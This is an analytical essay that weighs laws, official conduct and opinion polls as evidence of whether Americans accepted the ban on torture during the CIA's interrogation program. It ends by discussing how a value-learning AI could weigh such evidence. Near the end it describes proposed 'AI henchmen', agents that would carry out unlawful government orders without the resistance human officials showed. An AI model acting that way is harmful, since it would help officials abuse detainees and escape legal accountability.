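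Republicans on the committee took no part in the study, and six of them wrote in a dissent that the program had saved lives, according to KEYT. John Brennan, later the CIA's director, called the study a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). These objections are a bigger problem for the committee's conclusion that the methods did not work than for its count of prisoners, which came from the agency's files.

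The number of men the CIA waterboarded depends partly on what counts as waterboarding. Interrogators also used "water dousing", which could involve immersion and create a feeling of drowning, often without a board. AlterNet (2015) reports that at least 13 men went through it. The CIA could leave them out of its total of three because it had given the method another name.

The FBI records that the *New York Times* obtained in November 2026 concern the waterboard. Grenada Chronicle's *CIA tortured more people with waterboarding than US agency admitted* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera article, describes the translator's account in more detail. He told the FBI that he had passed three or four people "doing this" to a man in a hallway but had not taken part. The FBI's summary does not name the prison. The *Times* said it was probably the site the CIA called Cobalt, because the translator mentioned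 a prisoner's death that matched one there. The CIA has never acknowledged waterboarding anyone in Afghanistan.

Testimony from one witness who saw something in passing and described it years later would be fairly weak evidence alone. But the Senate study had already mentioned a photograph of a waterboard at Cobalt, and the CIA could not explain in 2013 why the waterboard was there, according to Business Insider's *The CIA May Have Waterboarded More People Than Admitted*. The photograph and the testimony support each other because they are independent.

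Senior officials had already approved waterboarding three people, so a fourth case would add little evidence of what they were willing to approve, though it would show more about how well they controlled the program. If interrogators at Cobalt waterboarded someone without permission, their conduct is poor evidence even of the CIA's policy. The disclosure also shows how slowly evidence of secret conduct emerges, since an observer in 2003 would have had none of it.

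### Euphemism, destroyed tapes and dissent

Officials avoided calling the CIA's methods "torture". The agency called them "enhanced interrogation techniques", and Bush called them "an alternative set of procedures" when he publicly acknowledged the program in 2006. Orpett notes that Bush had said a year earlier, "We do not torture."

In November 2005 CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, a week after the *Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons. Jose Rodriguez, the official who ordered this, said he wanted to protect the interrogators shown on the tapes. The motive is believable, but he could have hidden their faces without destroying the evidence of what they did.

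Several people inside the government objected. The Office of Professional Responsibility reports that at the July 2002 meeting, the FBI director's chief of staff said the bureau would not take part in the harsh interrogations, whether or not they were legal. The CIA's chief of interrogations later withdrew from the program. In an email about plans for one prisoner, he called it a train wreck "waiting to happen" (The Intercept, 2015). Attorney General John Ashcroft reportedly asked why they were discussing it in the White House and said history would not judge it kindly (Common Dreams).

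### Does hiding a breach concede the rule?

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered a similar problem in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which Nicaragua brought over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbors. The Court had to decide whether customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires, prohibited the use of force even though states often used it.

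The Court held that a rule can survive considerable disobedience, as long as states generally treat the disobedience as a breach. If a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the defense confirms the rule, whether or not the exception justifies what the state did. The American government had claimed self-defense, which the ban on force allows. The Court added that a state might help to change a rule if it claimed a new right and other states agreed.

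Much of the torture record fits this reasoning. When Bush said that the United States did not torture and that its methods were lawful, he was appealing to the rule. So were Yoo and Bybee when they argued about the meaning of "severe". Their claim about the President's war powers came close to claiming a new right, because the Convention allows no wartime exception, but they made it in a secret memo. Newspapers obtained the memo in June 2004, and the government disowned it within weeks. The Office of Legal Counsel issued a replacement that December, which rejected the "organ failure" standard and dropped the discussion of war powers as unnecessary. The office did not think the new standards would change its earlier conclusions, according to a summary of its *OLC Memo* (2005), so officials kept the methods after giving up the argument.

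The Court was discussing states that defended themselves in public. Someone who hides a breach gives no justification and may only be afraid of getting caught, so hiding it doesn't necessarily show respect for the rule. The CIA's lawyers clearly did worry about prosecution. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Summary of Advice on Interrogations* shows that the White House also received advice on whether interrogators could face charges at the International Criminal Court.

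The table compares how well three explanations fit what people in the government did.

| Action | They accepted the ban | They only feared punishment | They were protecting an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA hid its prisons | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| CIA lawyers asked for a promise of no prosecution | Possible | Fits | Poor fit |
| CIA officers destroyed the tapes | Possible | Fits | Possible |
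| The FBI stayed out even if the methods were legal | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| The chief of interrogations withdrew | Fits | Possible | Poor fit |

Secrecy alone therefore cannot show whether officials accepted the ban, because fear of punishment explains the CIA's behavior at least as well as a guilty conscience does. The best evidence of acceptance comes from officials who refused to take part.

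Secrecy is more useful as evidence of what officials thought other people valued. George Tenet, the CIA's director, believed that if the public found out about the program, many people "would believe we are torturers", according to CVT (2023). An interrogator ruled out a trial for one prisoner, telling him that "we can never let the world know" how he had been treated (PBS). Both expected a hostile reaction. They could have been wrong, and opinion polls measure public attitudes more directly. But they had good reason to judge the public's likely reaction carefully, since their careers and possibly their freedom depended on it.

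### Whom the officials represented

In April 2002 Rizzo recorded that colleagues had briefed five senior officials, including Ashcroft and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice, and that none had objected to the proposed methods. From that September, the CIA told the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees something about the program, but those leaders could not discuss it with most of their colleagues. These senior officials were few, and they relied on the same CIA reports and legal advice. By the formula for dependent votes, even 20 officials whose views had a correlation of 0.5 would count as only about two independent judgments.

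Elected governments make many decisions that the public knows nothing about. Voters had chosen Bush to run the country, and after the attacks they wanted him to prevent another. Some may even have preferred not to know how he did it. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Michael Walzer described the related problem of politicians with "dirty hands", who do wrong on behalf of the people they serve. If the public silently wanted officials to do such things, the torture program might express the public's values after all.

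But a decision that officials hid from the public doesn't show whether the public would have agreed to it. Bush's reelection in 2004 is weak evidence of public agreement. By then voters had seen the photographs from Abu Ghraib and could have read about the leaked memo, but neither candidate made torture a main issue.

In some cases, interrogators may not have been carrying out officials' decisions. The CIA's inspector general could not tell whether interrogators had abused Ammar al-Baluchi to get information or so that trainees would receive their certificates, according to Forever Wars' *His Torture Was 'On-The-Job-Practice' for CIA Interrogators' 'Certification'*.

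### The precommitment argument

A defender of the ban can accept that officials sincerely thought harsh methods were necessary in 2002 and still give their judgment less weight than the earlier law. The argument treats the ban as a precommitment and has three premises:

1. People foresee that fear will distort their judgment.
2. They bind themselves while they are calm.
3. The situation they feared arrives.

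The earlier, calm judgment is therefore the better guide to what people value. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. They were right to ignore him when he begged to be untied.

The comparison is easy to abuse. In 1871 Senator John Stockton of New Jersey described constitutions as chains that people put on in their sane moments to protect themselves in their frenzy. He was arguing against the Ku Klux Klan Act, which Congress passed to protect Black Southerners from terror. Anyone who dislikes a new law can call its supporters frenzied, so a critic who makes this argument needs independent evidence that fear has distorted the supporters' judgment.

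The record only partly supports the first premise, that people foresaw the effect of fear. The Convention's drafters certainly expected governments to invoke emergencies. But the State Department's explanation to the Senate was about governments using emergencies as an excuse, which is different from honest people losing their judgment.

There is better evidence that fear distorted judgment after the attacks. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues surveyed nearly a thousand Americans in late 2001, in a study published in 2003. On average, people thought they had about a one in five chance of being hurt by terrorism within a year, when the true risk was tiny. In an experiment within the survey, prompting people to feel fear raised their estimates of risk, and prompting them to feel anger lowered them.

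The evidence is mixed on whether the government's lawyers wrote the memos in a panic. David Margolis, who overruled the misconduct finding against Yoo and Bybee, said the ethics office had paid too little attention to the urgency of the time (Global Policy Forum). If urgency helps to excuse the memos, it is also a reason to trust them less. But Yoo told investigators he had felt little time pressure until near the end. He and his colleague worked on the first memo for more than three months, so they did not write it in a sudden panic. People can stay frightened for months, though, and officials who read new reports of possible attacks every morning had little chance to calm down.

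**Did Americans bind themselves?** In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster made famous the comparison between people who limit their own future choices and Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. He later doubted that it fits constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who wrote that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He also notes that a society has no one outside it to hold it to its commitments, the way the sailors held Ulysses to his.

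Elster's doubt applies even more to the torture ban. The senators of 1990 bound foreign governments, future presidents and interrogators, but gave up little themselves. The best reply is that the ban can still be wise when one group imposes it on another. A legislature that expects frightened presidents to go too far has foreseen the right danger, even if its members never imagined being frightened themselves. But this reply weakens the ban as evidence of values. Unlike Ulysses, who knew he would badly want to steer toward the Sirens, the senators may never have asked themselves how they would feel about the ban after an attack.

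Calm people make mistakes too. In 2011, Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein reported experiments in which people feeling a mild version of the suffering an interrogation method causes, such as cold or tiredness, rated the method as more severe than comfortable people did. Comfortable lawmakers who required mental harm to be "prolonged" may therefore have underestimated the suffering in a few minutes of terror. Calm people are likely to judge the danger of exceptions better than they judge how much a particular method hurts.

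Waldron objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that precommitment is a poor model for politics because people disagree in good faith both before and after they make a law. He compares two people who ask a friend to keep something from them. A drinker hands over his car keys and demands them back at midnight, and the friend should refuse. Bridget settles on one faith after years of religious doubt, locks up her theology books and gives her friend the key. Months later she has thoughtful new doubts and wants to read the books again. A friend who refuses her is taking sides between two views that she holds for reasons, rather than protecting her reason from her passions.

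On Waldron's view, we can't assume that the Americans of 2002 were like the drinker. Some of them had thought about torture and concluded that the ban was wrong, and calling them frightened would avoid answering their arguments.

This is a strong objection to letting judges overrule voters in the name of an old constitution, which was Waldron's main target. It is much weaker against the torture statute, because Congress could have amended the statute at any time if Americans had changed their minds. The officials who disagreed with it never asked Congress to change it. They acted more like a friend who takes Bridget's key and burns some of the books without telling her than like Bridget asking for the key herself. Waldron's concern for fair disagreement is therefore a reason to count the program as a breach.

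Official conduct after 9/11 may have changed because of new information rather than fear. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and showed that a small group would commit mass murder on American soil. Lawmakers in 1990 had not seen anything like it, and reasonable people change their minds when the facts change. If the earlier judgment rested on outdated facts, the fact that lawmakers made it calmly does not make it better.

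The attacks gave officials new information about how much harm terrorists could do, but not about whether torture would help stop them. Officials could also have asked Congress to change the law in response. In the autumn of 2001 they asked it for wide new powers, and it granted most of them within weeks. They never asked for an exception to the torture ban, even in a closed session.

A ban without exceptions gives up the rare real exceptions to avoid many false ones, because people in an emergency may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that torture would prevent a disaster in 1 of every 100 cases in which officials consider it, and that they recognize 95 percent of those. If calm officials also wrongly see a need for torture in 2 percent of the other cases, they are right about 32 percent of the time when they say they need it. If fear raises that error rate to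 30 percent, they are right only about 3 percent of the time.

The CIA's record suggests that such errors were common. The 26 people it wrongfully held were more than a fifth of the known prisoners. For years the government described Abu Zubaydah as one of al-Qaeda's leaders, though he was not a member, according to Grenada Chronicle. These were mistakes about who the prisoners were, not about whether torture worked, but interrogators can't get information from a prisoner they wrongly believe has it.

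So the precommitment argument is stronger as a defense of the rule against exceptions than as proof of what Americans valued. It is a good reason to prefer the earlier judgment on whether an emergency can justify torture, but a much weaker one on whether a particular method is torture. The senators of 1990 had hardly discussed that second question, and comfortable people tend to judge it badly.

### Breach or revision

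Conduct can revise a norm when the people responsible admit that they are departing from it, and a body with the authority to change it hears the objections and approves the change. President Lincoln met most of this standard after he suspended habeas corpus in 1861. Many people thought only Congress had that power, and he explained himself to Congress that July. Congress authorized such suspensions in 1863. The legal scholar Oren Gross has argued that officials who break the law in an emergency should always have to admit what they did and ask the public to approve or condemn it.

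Israel's government also made its claim fairly openly. In 1987 an official commission recommended letting interrogators use "a moderate measure of physical pressure", and the government accepted this but kept the details secret. Israelis could argue about the policy because they knew it existed. In 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use the methods at issue, and left the legislature to decide whether to grant that authority. Yoo had hoped to cite this ruling as support for the view that such methods were not torture. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that his colleague answered "Unfortunately, no" when he asked whether it contained any language they could use that way.

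Ordinary people can also revise a norm without announcing anything, if enough of them ignore it. Millions of Americans drank during Prohibition, which was good evidence that the ban had lost much of its support. The CIA program involved too few people to be similar evidence about the ban on torture.

The program of 2002 to 2004 therefore breached the ban on torture. Officials hid the program from the public and most of Congress, denied that it was torture, and dropped their boldest legal claim when that claim became public. From September 2006 the evidence is more mixed, because Bush defended the program openly and Congress narrowed the War Crimes Act, partly revising how far the law would punish treatment short of torture. Nobody with the power to change the ban on torture itself proposed doing so. An observer in 2003 should have judged the program by the ban, but been much less certain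 which methods Americans thought it covered.

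## Opinion polls on torture

Opinion polls are the only direct evidence of what the wider public thought. Some pollsters also asked about particular interrogation methods, which the Senate had barely discussed. But the answers depend heavily on the question.

In March 2003, Fox News asked whether people supported letting the government use "any means necessary, including physical torture" to get information from prisoners that would protect the country from future attacks. Forty-two percent were in favor and 44 percent were opposed. That September, ABC News asked about physically torturing terrorism suspects in an attempt to get information, and 23 percent were in favor and 73 percent opposed. The Iraq war, which began in March, may have changed some minds between the polls. The wording probably mattered more, because Fox described information that would protect the country, while ABC mentioned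 only an attempt to get information.

### Polls from 2001 to 2009

*U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009* (Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, 2010) collected 32 polls of about 30,000 people in total. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent supported it. The table gives some of the questions in shortened form.

| Date | What the question described | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
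| October 2001 | Torturing known terrorists who know details of future attacks | 45% | 53% |
| March 2003 | Any means, including torture, to get information that would protect the country | 42% | 44% |
| September 2003 | Torturing suspects in an attempt to get information | 23% | 73% |
| November 2005 | Torturing suspects who may know details of future attacks | 38% | 56% |
| August 2006 | Allowing the torture of suspects as a way to prevent attacks | 15% | 81% |
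| April 2009 | Torturing suspects to gain important information | 49% | 47% |

Gronke and colleagues conclude that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush presidency, even when pollsters assured them that it would work. They are right that no poll from those years shows a majority in favor, but in five of the 27 polls taken before Bush left office, half of respondents or fewer opposed it. Most of the assurances were also weak. In October 2001, for example, pollsters told respondents that the prisoners knew about future attacks, but didn't tell them that torture would make the prisoners talk. Fox came closest to promising success, and in both 2002 and 2003 fewer than half of its respondents opposed torture.

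Carlson (2005), in *Public Believes U.S. Government Has Tortured Prisoners*, reports that 74 percent of respondents to the November 2005 poll believed American troops or officials had tortured prisoners in Iraq and elsewhere. Bush denied it that same month. Many Americans therefore objected to something they thought their government was doing, as one would expect on the unenforced-values reading. Among Republicans, however, 51 percent were willing to have suspects tortured, compared with 27 percent of Democrats.

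Troops had more reason than most people to want information from prisoners. Gronke and colleagues include a 2006 survey of troops serving in Iraq, in which 56 percent of Marines and 59 percent of Army soldiers rejected torture even to save a comrade's life.

Support for torture first reached a majority, 52 percent, in June 2009, when Dick Cheney was publicly defending the CIA's methods. Gronke and colleagues suspect that torture had become a party symbol, a way for Republicans to show toughness. They cite a survey in which Republicans had become less supportive of a complete ban since 2004 but more restrictive about particular methods. If the researchers are right, some people who said they supported torture were mainly showing which party they belonged to.

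### "Rarely" and "never"

Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009) reports a poll of 742 people that April. Fifteen percent said that torturing suspected terrorists to get important information was often justified, 34 percent said sometimes, 22 percent rarely and 25 percent never. Gronke and colleagues follow Pew's usual practice of adding "rarely" to "never", which gives 47 percent opposed. Instead counting everyone who would allow torture in at least a few cases gives 71 percent in favor.

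The 25 percent who answered "never" when given four choices may understate agreement with the Convention, which allows no exceptions, because the size of that group depends on the alternatives offered. When ABC News and the *Washington Post* offered only "acceptable in some cases" and "never acceptable" in May 2004, 63 percent chose "never". CBS News and the *New York Times* also offered two choices in 2006, and 56 percent chose "never". Many people who would pick "rarely" from a list of four seem to choose "never" when they have only two choices.

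A person can consistently think torture would be right in a rare case and still want a law against it without exceptions, because officials would claim the exception too often. Few pollsters have asked about the law separately from the act. In July 2006, World Public Opinion asked people to choose between letting governments use some torture to save innocent lives and keeping clear rules against it. Fifty-eight percent chose clear rules, and 36 percent chose allowing some torture.

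### Naming the methods

In 2004, two polls asked about particular methods without calling them torture. The Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA) told some respondents that a prisoner very probably had information that could be critical to stopping an attack. ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked only whether each method was acceptable in some cases. The table shows the share who rejected each method.

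| Method | PIPA | ABC/*Post* |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual humiliation | 89% | 84% |
| Electric shocks | 81% | 82% |
| Holding the head under water | 81% | 78% |
| Punching or kicking | 81% | 69% |
| Forced nudity | 75% | 74% |
| Extreme heat or cold | 65% | 58% |
| Withholding food and water | 54% | 61% |
| Stress positions | 47% | Not asked |
| Loud noise for long periods | 43% | 45% |
| Sleep deprivation | 35% | 33% |

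Majorities rejected seven of the ten methods, even when PIPA described an emergency. The two pollsters described the situation very differently, yet these results are much more consistent than the answers to general questions. People seem to have firmer opinions about specific methods, such as electric shocks, than about "torture" in general.

These polls help show which methods Americans would have expected a ban to cover, a question the Senate's record left open. The public clearly rejected two methods the Justice Department had approved, waterboarding and nudity, and mostly accepted two others, stress positions and sleep deprivation. Gallup's *A Retrospective Look at How Americans View Torture* gives similar results for 2005, when only 16 percent thought it right to strap prisoners to boards and force their heads under water, while 49 percent thought it right to deprive them of sleep "for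 several days".

Some respondents may have supported sleep deprivation because they imagined a night or two of poor sleep. The CIA kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, often standing. Respondents at home may also have underrated the suffering, as comfortable participants did in Nordgren and colleagues' experiments.

Vague questions have the opposite effect. When Gallup asked in 2009 about "harsh interrogation techniques" without naming any, 55 percent said they were justified and 36 percent did not. Mentioning the law may lower support. In a 2006 Gallup poll, nearly six in ten said the CIA should follow the Geneva Conventions when questioning suspects, while 38 percent preferred "more forceful techniques".

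### After the Senate report

Pew Research Center's *About Half See CIA Interrogation Methods as Justified* (2014) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults taken in December 2014, days after the Senate Intelligence Committee published its study of the CIA program. Overall, 51 percent called the methods justified, 29 percent called them unjustified, and 20 percent had no opinion. The question did not use the word "torture". Among Republicans, 76 percent called the methods justified and 12 percent unjustified, compared with 37 and 46 percent among Democrats.

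Brookings' *Americans Have Taken Ownership of the CIA's Interrogation Program* argues that the public had knowingly endorsed torture. It cites an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll in which 59 percent supported the program, although 49 percent called it torture and 38 percent said it wasn't. When asked about torture in the future, 17 percent said it was often justified, 40 percent sometimes, 19 percent rarely and 20 percent never. *The Washington Times* (2014) reported a CBS poll of 1,003 adults in which 69 percent considered waterboarding torture.

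This seriously challenges the view that Americans accepted the program only because officials had given it a milder name. But the public did not endorse most of the tactics interrogators used. YouGov's *Most Americans think torture can be justified*, from the same week, covered nine tactics in the Senate's study, and only sleep deprivation won majority approval. People rejected waterboarding by 45 percent to 35, and three-quarters rejected "rectal feeding". In an earlier YouGov poll that year, only 27 percent said they would waterboard a suspected terrorist themselves, while 47 percent said they wouldn't.

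The Senate's study seems to have changed few minds. The share who told YouGov that torture was never justified was 22 percent in April and 24 percent after the study came out. Pew Research Center found that people who followed the news about the study very closely were more likely than others to have an opinion, but they still disagreed. Among them, 59 percent called the methods justified and 34 percent called them unjustified, compared with 49 and 27 percent of others.

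### Experiments with the question

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Separate polls also differ in whom they asked and when, so comparing them cannot isolate that effect.

Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit doubted the December 2014 headlines reporting that Americans supported torture. In *Are Americans really okay with torture?* (2018), they varied whether the question mentioned the September 11 attacks, linked the policy to the Bush administration, named the tactics, or raised the consequences for American interests abroad. Respondents gave the policy slim support at most, and they opposed it substantially in some versions.

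Other experiments changed a single word or name. Rios and Mischkowski found less support for practices described as "torture" than for the same practices described as "enhanced interrogation", according to Ohio University (2019). Respondents also accepted more abuse when the detainee had an Arab name, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?*. The second result is more troubling for inferring a society's values, because it suggests that some people who oppose torture in general make an exception for particular groups.

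Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, tested whether the law changes opinion. In an experiment within two national surveys of Americans, he told some respondents about international legal commitments against torture. This reduced support for torture, most of all in the scenarios where the pressure to use it was greatest. Whether the rules were formally binding made little difference, while precise rules and enforcement by an outside body mattered more. The effect also varied with respondents' political ideology.

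The effect of law on opinion is probably modest. In a similar experiment published in 2016, Chilton and Versteeg found that slightly more than half of respondents supported torture when they heard nothing about law. Telling other respondents that torture violated international or constitutional law did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount.

If Wallace is right, polls and laws are not fully independent evidence. Some of the Americans who opposed torture in 2003 may have done so partly because they knew it was illegal. In that case, treating the Convention and the polls as separate signs that Americans rejected torture counts some of the evidence twice. People may also treat the law itself as a reason to oppose torture. Someone who stops supporting torture on learning that their country promised not to use it values keeping promises.

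### Misjudging the majority

During the Bush years, many journalists wrote that most Americans supported torture if it would stop an attack. Gronke and colleagues think these journalists overestimated how many people shared their own opinion, a tendency called false consensus. To test this, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people nationally just before the 2008 election, asking respondents for their own view of torture and then for the view of the "average American".

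The 15 percent who thought torture was often justified believed that more than a third of the public agreed with them. The 30 percent who answered "sometimes" believed that 62 percent did. Those who answered "never", 29 percent of the public, were much more accurate, though they overestimated "sometimes" by 10 points and underestimated "often" by the same amount. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents overestimated support for torture.

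Gronke and colleagues suggest that false consensus also explains why Cheney thought the public was behind him. This is plausible, but they did not survey any politicians or journalists. Unlike Cheney, the CIA's director had expected a hostile public reaction. False consensus also can't explain why journalists who opposed torture made the same mistake.

The journalists may not have been as wrong as the study suggests. A reader of The Monkey Cage's *A False Consensus about Public Opinion on Torture*, a blog post about the survey, replied that people who answer "rarely" probably have an imminent attack in mind. If so, about 70 percent of the public would have accepted torture in an extreme enough case. The journalists would then have been right about public opinion on torture in an emergency, and wrong only if they inferred that Americans wanted torture as a regular policy.

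The same thing happened in 2014. The Conversation's *Americans are deeply divided about torture* quotes a *Washington Post* writer as saying that most Americans were fine with torture, even when it was called torture. Someone who read only such headlines would not have learned that the public objected to most of the methods.

An observer who learns about opinion from press coverage, as a language model largely does, should be careful about counting articles, because reporters read the same polls and one another's stories. By the formula for dependent votes, 50 articles whose conclusions have a correlation of 0.9 provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. Coverage may also change the opinions it describes. The study *Breaking Bad* found that telling people about earlier survey results can increase their support for war crimes. It is safer to count the answers to the original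 poll questions, keeping "rarely" separate from "never".

### Newer surveys

Acceptance of torture was unusually high in March 2016. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,976 people, 63 percent said torture was often or sometimes justified against terrorists, and 15 percent said it never was (TIME). Twenty-five percent answered "often" (The Washington Times, 2016). Interviewing began on 22 March, the day bombers killed 32 people in Brussels, and two-thirds of respondents expected an attack in the United States within six months. The precommitment argument would predict this result, since people seem to accept torture more readily when they are afraid.

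The World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016) reports a Red Cross survey from the same year in which nearly half of Americans accepted torture as part of war, a larger share than in most of the other countries surveyed. When Pew offered two choices in January 2017, 49 percent said no circumstances would make torture acceptable in fighting terrorism, and 48 percent said some would.

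More recent polls measure fear of terrorism more directly than support for torture. In AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021), 54 percent of Americans thought it was sometimes necessary to give up rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, down from nearly two-thirds in 2011. Outside the Beltway's *What Americans Think 25 Years After 9/11* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2026 in which 20 percent named foreign terrorism as the biggest threat to the safety of average Americans, behind domestic terrorism (33 percent) and random violence such as mass shootings (42 percent). Much of the support for torturing foreign suspects may have faded along with fear of foreign terrorism, so the numbers from 2014 and 2016 may no longer hold in late 2026.

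### What a poll measures

Poll respondents face no consequences for their answers. Most have little reason to lie, though some may want to impress the interviewer. The greater problem is that they have no reason to think hard. Someone who knows that one answer among a thousand won't change interrogation policy can reasonably say the first thing that comes to mind.

A good poll represents the country much better than any legislature. Pew Research Center's 742 interviews in April 2009 had a margin of error of four percentage points, the same as a perfectly random sample of about 600 people. Senators' votes depend on one another, and senators differ from the people they represent. In 1990, 98 of the 100 senators were men, and in Pew's 2014 poll, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to call the CIA's methods justified.

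A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance but not the effect of question wording, so the 29-point gap in opposition between the two 2003 polls would probably have remained even if each pollster had interviewed a million people.

Answers also mix values with beliefs about facts. In the 2014 poll, 56 percent thought the CIA's methods had produced intelligence that helped prevent attacks. Some of them would presumably have objected to the program if they had thought it useless. Such beliefs are hard to change. In two survey experiments reported in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), the great majority of respondents did not accept practical arguments that torture doesn't work.

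### Giving people time to think

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they considered an issue properly. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public.
2. They invite the same people to meet, usually for a weekend, and send them briefing material that advocates on different sides have checked.
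3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and put their questions to experts who disagree.
4. They answer the original questions again.

The final answers in a deliberative poll are closer to considered judgments than the answers to an ordinary poll. The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, was about crime. The share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent, and participants also became more protective of defendants' rights. At a similar event in Texas in 2019, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to one-third.

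Such changes are large, but they have more than one possible explanation. Participants may change their answers because they learn something, or because confident speakers and the organizers' choice of experts sway them. People who will give up a weekend to discuss policy may also differ from those who won't, even if researchers chose both at random. And the result doesn't describe the wider public, since everyone else still holds the views they had before. The answers people give before deliberating are better for predicting an election, while the later answers are better for inferring what people value after reflection, provided that the briefing was fair.

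Nobody appears to have held a deliberative poll on torture. One would be useful because participants could learn how long the CIA kept prisoners awake, hear the best case that harsh methods had saved lives, and say separately whether torture works, whether it is ever right, and whether the law should allow exceptions. Respondents in survey experiments received practical arguments poorly, which suggests that opinion might move less than it did on prisons. But they heard an argument only briefly and could not question anyone about it.

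### When a poll should outweigh a statute

A poll is better evidence of what a society values than a statute is when opinion has clearly changed and the law has not. In 1993 Congress passed a law that barred openly gay people from the armed forces. That year, 44 percent of Americans told ABC News and the *Washington Post* that gay people should be able to serve openly. By 2008 the figure was 75 percent, including most Republicans, but Congress did not repeal the ban until December 2010. Nine days before the Senate's final vote, a bill containing the repeal had stalled on a vote of 57 to 40 because it needed 60 votes.

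An observer in 2008 should have believed the polls because the change in opinion was large, had continued for 15 years and included both parties. The Senate's rules also allowed a law to survive after most people had stopped agreeing with it.

Opinion on torture doesn't meet this standard. Support rose between 2005 and 2016, but it depended on the wording, differed greatly between the parties and peaked in a week of terrorist attacks. The Senate voted for stricter interrogation limits in June 2015, six months after polls had found that about half the public considered the CIA's methods justified, so the law was not left over from an earlier period. But the senators were not clearly defying the public, because their limits ruled out waterboarding and forced nudity, and most polls that named those methods had found more people against them than for them.

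Polls can also outweigh a statute when its wording leaves a question open, such as whether waterboarding is torture. The polls of 2004 and 2005 are better evidence of Americans' views on this point than the statute's requirement of "prolonged" mental harm, because few Americans had read the statute. Large majorities rejected holding prisoners' heads under water, even though they had not been told that it did lasting damage.

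Majority opinion is much less useful as a reason to remove a protection from people the majority fears. OpenGlobalRights points out that lynch mobs also had majority support among those present, and that lynching in the United States became rare only when sheriffs and courts stopped deferring to the crowd. A poll of such a crowd would have accurately measured its wishes but left out the man the crowd meant to hang, just as polls of Americans on interrogation leave out the prisoners.

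## How a value-learning system could weigh laws, polls and conduct

A historian can form an overall impression of what Americans valued from the laws, the polls and the interrogation program, but a value-learning system needs an explicit rule for how far each piece of evidence should change its conclusion. Researchers who want AI systems to learn from law have written a good deal about why law deserves attention, but much less about how to weight each law.

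### Proposals to use law as a source of values

Some early proposals relied on the claim that law records what people value. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, treats democratic law and "consensus ethics" as essentially the same, because people arrive at both by reasoning and negotiating, and a large majority of those affected should agree to both. Nay (2023; first circulated in 2022), in *Law Informs Code*, describes public law as a constantly updated record of what a society wants. Because legislators who misjudge public opinion can lose their jobs, Nay compares a statute to a collection of polls that experts have weighted by reliability. Nay ranks actual polls second to law, because pollsters ask only about mainstream issues and the answers depend on the wording.

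Nay's argument works only if voters can find out how their representatives voted. It fits the Senate's recorded vote against cruelty in 2005 fairly well, but it hardly fits the approval of the Convention in 1990, when the Senate did not record how each senator voted and few voters had heard of the treaty.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly from legitimacy. It proposes that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert, should serve whoever directs them but refuse to break the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Its greatest concern is governments, because legal immunities protect officials from lawsuits and henchmen would be more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. A government that used henchmen would lose the kind of resistance the CIA program met when the FBI refused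 to take part and the CIA's chief of interrogations withdrew.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat law as a side constraint, a limit on how an agent may pursue its tasks. They prefer law to values that AI developers choose, partly because the US Constitution divides lawmaking among bodies with different electorates, so a new law in effect needs the approval of a supermajority. But this reasoning applies equally to every federal statute, including the PATRIOT Act.

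Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also base their argument largely on legitimate process. In a democracy, lawmakers answer to the public, many officials have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts settle disputes about what a rule means. A company, by contrast, can write the principles for its AI system with little public scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound", a minimum that other methods should add to, because the law leaves out much of what people care about.

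The text of a law can overstate what lawmakers value if they wrote it expecting imperfect enforcement. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Lawmakers who expect the police to overlook minor speeding may set a lower limit than the one they want drivers to keep to.

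These proposals leave open how to weigh one law against another as evidence. Nay comes closest to addressing this, and calls it an important area for research. He suggests that recent laws may be more current evidence of public attitudes, and that a system could learn from a law's history by treating its drafting, passage and amendment as a series of decisions. But recency alone would be a poor guide, because it would give the 2006 act that shielded interrogators more weight than the ban on cruelty that Congress had passed a year earlier.

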